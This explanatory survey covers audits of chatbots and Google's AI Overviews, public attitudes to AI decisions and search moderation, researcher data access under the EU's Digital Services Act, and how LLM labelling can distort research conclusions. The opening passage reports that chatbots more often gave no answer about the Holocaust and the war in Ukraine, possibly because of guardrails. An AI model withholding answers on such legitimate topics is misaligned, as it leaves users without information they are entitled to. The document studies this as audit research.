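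The preprint, *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023), reports that the chatbots were significantly more likely to give no answer in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. They also avoided answering more often when asked about the Holocaust and the war in Ukraine, and the researchers suggest that guardrails may be the reason. No factor the researchers examined had a statistically significant effect on wrong verdicts about whether a statement was true, though a real effect could have been too small to detect. Language and the choice of chatbot did affect how well the chatbots identified conspiracy theories.

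Kuznetsova and colleagues chose two chatbots built on the same family of models because they wanted to compare settings and guardrails, not the models themselves. But ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and Bing Chat on the newer GPT-4, so the comparison does not separate the effects of settings and guardrails from those of the model. ChatGPT scored higher despite its older model, which suggests that a more advanced model was not enough to make a chatbot better at this task. All the false statements had circulated before 2021, and fact-checkers or scientists had already debunked them. A new rumour would be a harder test because no correction would be available to the model.

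### AI answers in Google Search

People can now get AI-written answers from search engines as well as chatbots. In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States. These summaries usually appear above the ordinary search results, and they had more than two billion monthly users by mid-2025. An older feature, the featured snippet, shows a passage from a single web page as a direct answer. Sometimes both appear on the same results page, so an auditor can check whether they agree.

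Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, made that check for questions about pregnancy and baby care. Urman was third of seven authors. The team chose the subject because mistakes can be serious and many people rely on what they find online. In one survey of pregnant women, 85 per cent had used Google to learn about pregnancy, but only 42 per cent had checked online information with a doctor.

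People also search steadily for information about pregnancy. Pregnancy and baby care together account for only 0.05 per cent of the episodes in GoogleTrendArchive, so the researchers took their queries from a public collection of 10.4 million real Bing searches. They selected 1,037 questions of different types. They also rewrote 157 yes-or-no questions in neutral, positive and negative forms, such as whether it is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants to have juice, which added 471 queries and brought the total to 1,508. On 8 and 9 April 2025, automated browsers submitted the queries to Google from a New York address without logging in. The researchers also ran checks from five locations and found no significant differences.

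AI Overviews appeared for 84 per cent of the queries and featured snippets for about a third. Both appeared for 322 queries. Three coders compared the two answers to each of these queries and judged 32.3 per cent of the pairs inconsistent. The share rose to 40.7 per cent when they compared only the sentences Google highlighted, which might be all a hurried reader reads.

Few of these inconsistencies were direct contradictions. In the full answers, 1.8 per cent of pairs, or about six, gave opposite advice. Another 18.7 per cent gave different numbers, such as for how long baby acne lasts, and 11.8 per cent differed in other ways, such as in the conditions they attached or the part of the question they addressed. In total, about 104 of the 1,508 queries, or 7 per cent, produced a conflicting pair. One of the direct contradictions concerned whether pregnant women can eat feta cheese, which can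 carry listeria, a bacterium that can trigger a miscarriage.

The researchers did not check the answers against medical evidence. When two answers are inconsistent, at least one may be wrong or incomplete, but the study cannot establish which. Answers that agree may also be wrong.

Only 11 per cent of AI Overviews and 7 per cent of featured snippets advised consulting a health professional. Hu and colleagues find this concerning, but they acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice. A question about when babies start to crawl, for example, may not need it. Explicit advice to see a professional appeared in 13 to 21 per cent of AI Overviews for the rewritten questions, depending on the wording, compared with 0 to 9 per cent for the other question types. Many of the rewritten questions asked about safety.

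The evidence on sources is more favourable to AI Overviews. Shops, social media and other sources of low credibility supplied 17 per cent of links to the most frequently cited websites in AI Overviews, 9 per cent in featured snippets and 35 per cent in the ordinary results. However, featured snippets drew on business and shopping sites more often than the ordinary results did. The tone of a question had no statistically significant effect on the tone of the AI Overview (*p* = 0.08), but negative questions produced featured snippets nearly twice as often as neutral ones.

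In the code of the results pages, the researchers also found 157 AI Overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16 per cent of these had little to do with the question, compared with 1 per cent of the visible ones, and they agreed with the featured snippet much less often. Many of the hidden overviews contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. With Bard, Urman and Makhortykh could see only that an answer was missing. In this audit, the researchers could read what Google's guardrail had withheld, but they still had no access to the rule that Google applied.

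## Surveys of public attitudes and work on how audits are done

Audits record what search engines and chatbots do, but not whether people want this. Urman has helped run surveys on that question. She has also studied her own field, asking who can carry out audits, which places and languages auditors neglect, and how far researchers can trust a language model to classify their data.

### Swiss attitudes to decisions by AI

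*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared Swiss public opinion of AI before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Urman was the second of six authors. A polling company surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, and weighted the answers to match the Swiss population.

Respondents rated how acceptable AI would be for making each of seven decisions and chose how much control a human should have. The decisions were detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a medical treatment and releasing a prisoner.

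Across the seven scenarios, the share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9 to 30.1 per cent. Part of this was a hardening of existing opposition. The milder answer, "rather not acceptable", fell slightly, so negative answers as a whole rose by only about five points, from 47 to 52 per cent. Views on human control changed as follows:

| Preferred arrangement | 2022 | 2023 |
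|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a human checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Two-thirds of answers in 2023 still favoured some combination of human and machine. Baumann and colleagues report in one part of their paper that acceptance fell significantly in four scenarios, and in another part that it fell significantly in five. Their tables don't show which number is correct, because none includes a test of the change for each scenario. They also report a significant increase in support for human control in five scenarios.

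The survey cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change. The two waves were separate samples taken 17 months apart, and other events in between could also have affected the answers. There was no comparison group unaware of ChatGPT, since 96 per cent of the second sample had heard of it. The scenarios were not about chatbots, and the introduction gave examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars. Baumann and colleagues suggest that news reports about the failures of language models made people more sceptical of AI in general, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The second wave also describes opinion in 2023, more than three years ago.

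They also report that the gaps between social groups widened. Average acceptance for medical diagnosis, on a five-point scale, fell from 2.68 to 2.40 among people with the least education but hardly changed among university graduates. Acceptance also fell more among women than men, and more among French speakers than German speakers. These findings are less certain than the overall shift because the researchers estimated the gaps separately for each year. For example, the gender gap on medical diagnosis was 0.37 points in 2022 and 0.51 in 2023. Their estimates imply a standard error of about 0.15 for that increase of 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance. The education gap on loan decisions grew from 0.25 to 0.53, and this increase is better supported because it is about twice its standard error.

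Baumann and colleagues want regulators to distinguish more finely between uses of AI. The EU's AI Act puts medical and recruitment systems in the same "high-risk" category, but the Swiss respondents accepted AI more readily for diagnosis than for hiring. The researchers also suggest giving citizens a formal role in overseeing AI, perhaps through advisory boards, and testing systems with public input before wider release. Together with Urman's papers on auditing, these joint proposals are the best record of her public positions on AI. She does not appear to have commented publicly on extreme risks from AI.

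### What Americans want search engines to hide

The conspiracy theory audit found that Google returned far fewer pages promoting such theories than its rivals. In *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search*, Urman, Hannak and Makhortykh (2023) asked whether people want search engines to intervene in this way. On 22 August 2022, they surveyed a sample of 398 American adults representative by age, sex and ethnicity.

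The researchers read the policies of six search engines and identified three practices: warning users about a page, moving it down the results and removing it. They then asked about each practice for misleading pages and for pages that some users might find offensive. They left out illegal content because the law, not the company, determines what happens to it.

| Practice | Misleading pages: support / oppose | Offensive pages: support / oppose |
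|---|---|---|
| Warn users | 84% / 10% | 85% / 8% |
| Move down the results | 64% / 22% | 54% / 32% |
| Remove | 58% / 30% | 43% / 41% |

The margin of error for a sample of this size is up to five points, so opinion on removing offensive pages was evenly split. The article's discussion section gives support for warnings as 74 and 77 per cent, without explaining the difference. Those figures may leave out people who only "somewhat" supported warnings.

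More conservative respondents were less supportive of every practice except removing offensive pages, where political views made no significant difference. Each additional point on a scale from 0 (extremely liberal) to 10 (extremely conservative) was associated with about 22 per cent lower odds of a more favourable answer on warnings about misleading pages. Frequent users of DuckDuckGo were less likely to support removing either misleading or offensive pages, even after the researchers controlled for political views. Age and education had no significant effect.

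People who trusted search results were more likely to support warnings. Trust made no significant difference to support for removal, but people who thought search engines were free of political and commercial influence were more supportive of it. Urman and colleagues suggest that users accept drastic measures only from a company they consider independent, but they have not yet tested this explanation.

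The respondents saw no examples of misleading or offensive pages, so two people who both want warnings may disagree about which pages deserve one. The survey does little to help a search engine decide such cases. Urman had warned since her doctorate against generalising from the United States, and she and her co-authors limit these findings to Americans. They also argue that companies should not adopt a measure just because it is the most popular, since it may not be the most effective.

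### Who is able to carry out an audit

Outsiders can check how a company moderates content only if they can test its systems. Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan had argued in a 2021 keynote that researchers should have a "right to audit". He had also challenged an American law that made it a crime to break a website's terms of service. In March 2020, a court ruled that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites was not a crime. Sandvig considered the ruling too narrow because companies can still threaten to sue, and researchers may not be able to afford a defence even if they would win. Spotify and Meta had threatened researchers with legal action.

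Sandvig thought the right should be uncontroversial because social scientists have long run more intrusive studies. In one American study from the early 1970s, pairs of observers posed as couples and asked about flats in 25 apartment houses. White couples were told a flat was available 80 per cent of the time, and minority couples less than half the time. Such studies take up landlords' time, whereas a few automated accounts would barely affect a large platform.

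In *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023) agree that the legal risks are a serious obstacle, but point out that some systems are out of reach even if the law allows fake accounts. An outsider can send queries to Google, but not to the software that a government uses to assess visa applications or that a bank uses to assess loans.

Companies also have little reason to permit scraping, the automated copying of web pages. A blanket ban takes little effort and keeps out commercial rivals, so many companies have one even if they do not object to research. One of the three researchers received permission from a large platform and asked for confirmation to show a journal, but the platform's legal department advised against providing it. TikTok's terms allowed non-commercial scraping in 2021 but banned all automated extraction by the end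 of 2022.

The risks also differ between researchers. Tenured professors can usually rely on their university's lawyers, but early-career researchers often cannot, and they may depend on their next contract for a residence permit as well as an income. Sandvig proposed that tenured researchers take on the risky audits. Urman and colleagues caution that white men are overrepresented among tenured staff, so the field would miss problems that other people might notice.

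Official access schemes can be unfair too. Urman and two colleagues had helped students apply for Twitter's academic data service, and Twitter rejected some applications but immediately approved others that were almost identical. In the first round of Social Science One, a scheme for sharing Facebook data, only two of the 13 project leaders appeared to be women. The researchers could not tell why, because the scheme did not publish its success rates.

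They also question whether researchers always act in the public interest. Researchers build careers on exclusive data and may want to keep competitors away from it. An audit can also harm users, for instance if someone posts offensive material in a self-help forum to see whether the platform removes it.

Much of this evidence comes from the personal experience of the three and their colleagues, so it shows that these problems occur but not how often. They mainly recommend making openness more attractive than prohibition, through research that companies find useful and laws that require them to share data. They also want auditors to involve users in designing audits and to study more languages. They do not draft a specific right to audit.

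### Data access under EU law in 2026

Their example of such a law was the EU's Digital Services Act. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the EU population use each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services subject to these rules, classifying it as a search engine.

Article 40 of the Act requires these companies to give researchers access to data. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a report on a keynote by Katrin Weller of GESIS, Bruns (2026) describes this as helpful but not a perfect solution. Neither the Act nor the more detailed rules under it define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that this allows companies to offer only anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. Compliance is also incomplete.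 In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

The Act addresses only some of the concerns that Urman and her co-authors raised. It gives researchers a legal claim to data, so they no longer depend entirely on a company's goodwill. But researchers must still pass a vetting process to get the data that Article 40 reserves for studies of systemic risk, and Urman and her co-authors had warned that such screening can favour well-connected institutions. Google and Bing are the only conventional search engines on the list, which leaves out Yandex, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and Baidu, all of which Urman has audited. The rules also don't cover government systems for visas or policing.

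Companies on the list must also publish yearly risk assessments and reports by outside auditors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a new searchable library of these documents. The reports can help researchers decide what to test, but they don't replace tests that researchers design themselves.

### Which countries, languages and platforms auditors study

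The paper on the right to audit had described the field as Western- and English-centred, based mainly on an earlier review and a database search. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) checked this description with a count in *WEIRD Audits?*. "WEIRD" is a term from psychology for societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 3,590 papers published up to the end of 2024. Urman screened the titles and abstracts and kept 280 for full reading, of which 176 met the criteria. Each paper had to report an empirical test of a system that ordinary people can use directly, which ruled out studies of tools such as police facial recognition.

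The United States featured in 100 of the 176 papers, Germany in 24, the United Kingdom in 10, France in 8 and Russia in 7. The imbalance in languages was even greater. English was an explicit focus of 132 papers, or three-quarters, although it accounts for only about half of all online content. German was a focus of 15 papers and Russian of 9. Only five papers examined Chinese and none examined Hindi, although each language has hundreds of millions of speakers.

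Google Search was the most studied platform, with 67 papers, followed by YouTube with 31 and Bing with 16. Instagram appeared in only two. The reviewers also criticise how auditors classify people, since 32 of the 38 papers on gender treated it as binary.

Urman and colleagues used English search terms, which could have exaggerated the dominance of English, so they also searched in five other European languages and Chinese. They found no further empirical audits. The review includes 13 papers on generative AI, but it probably undercounts studies of chatbots, because many researchers who test them do not call their work auditing. The two coders agreed on a paper's language only 80 per cent of the time, but errors on that scale could not explain a gap of 132 to 15.

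The causes of the imbalance are less clear. People can open Google almost anywhere, so technical access is a poor explanation. The legal and career risks described in the earlier paper may still matter. Researchers may also prefer to study their own countries. That fits the United States, where 96 of the papers had at least one author, but not Switzerland, whose researchers contributed to 15 papers, none of which focused on Switzerland. None of the papers covering Russia had an author based there.

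An audit in English may reveal little about results in Hindi, because even an algorithm that works identically everywhere selects from different material in each language. Urman and colleagues recommend partnering with researchers in neglected regions and giving them more places on editorial boards and conference committees.

### When a language model labels the data

Auditors also have to classify what they collect. In the AI Overviews study, three people did this by hand, but many researchers now use a language model. Urman was third of seven authors on *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which measured how often this leads to a false conclusion.

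Suppose someone wants to know whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They use a model to label every sentence as left or right, then compare the parties with a statistical test. A different model or differently worded instructions would change some of the labels. If the changes fall unevenly between the parties, they can create a difference, hide one or reverse it. The researchers call this "LLM hacking", whether or not it is deliberate.

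They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several versions of the instructions for each task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with the models' labels and once with reference labels, which mostly came from people. For GPT-4o, the model with the lowest overall risk, the results were:

| Error | Share of hypotheses affected with GPT-4o | Share for which at least one combination of model and instructions produced the error |
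|---|---|---|
| Finding a difference that the reference labels do not show | 26% | 94.4% |
| Missing a difference that they do show | 32% | 98.1% |
| Finding a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 68.3% |

The first row covers hypotheses where the reference labels showed no significant difference, and the other two rows cover hypotheses where they showed one. GPT-4o was therefore wrong in 26 per cent of the first group and 36 per cent of the second. Its overall risk, 31 per cent, is the average of the two. For the smallest models, the risk was about 50 per cent, only slightly below the 53 per cent from labelling the texts at random. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference, its estimate of the size was off by about 40 per cent on average.

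The right-hand column shows what a dishonest researcher could achieve by trying combinations until one gave the desired answer. The figures are high partly because each task had at least 90 combinations, including some with very weak models. With only the seven best models, the researcher could still find a false difference for 69.7 per cent of the hypotheses that should have shown none.

These percentages do not estimate how many published studies are wrong. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword, such as tweets with and without the word "Trump", rather than from information in the original datasets. The reference result can also be wrong, and when it is close to the threshold for statistical significance, a few changed labels are enough to move the result across it, which counts as an error. Errors were most common near that threshold but also occurred far from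 it. The test was easier than real research in one respect, because the team had removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed.

On some tasks, models that scored above 0.93 out of 1 for labelling accuracy still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The conclusion depends on whether the mistakes fall evenly across the groups being compared, which an overall accuracy score does not show. Careful wording of the instructions made little difference.

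The researchers tested 21 remedies and found that human labels gave important protection against false positives. Statistical corrections that combine human and machine labels also helped, but they caused more real differences to be missed. The team advises researchers to use the most capable model available, register their choices in advance and report the results from every combination they tried.

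The models in the study are from the generation of GPT-4o, so its error rates may not hold for current ones. Risk fell as models became more capable, but only slightly among the largest. Researchers were still concerned about the underlying problem in 2026. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that rewording the instructions or changing the model could reverse a conclusion, and that ordinary confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty. Collecting more data narrows the intervals without removing the error. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers commit to their analysis before the model they will use comes out, which would prevent them from adjusting their instructions to get the answer they want.
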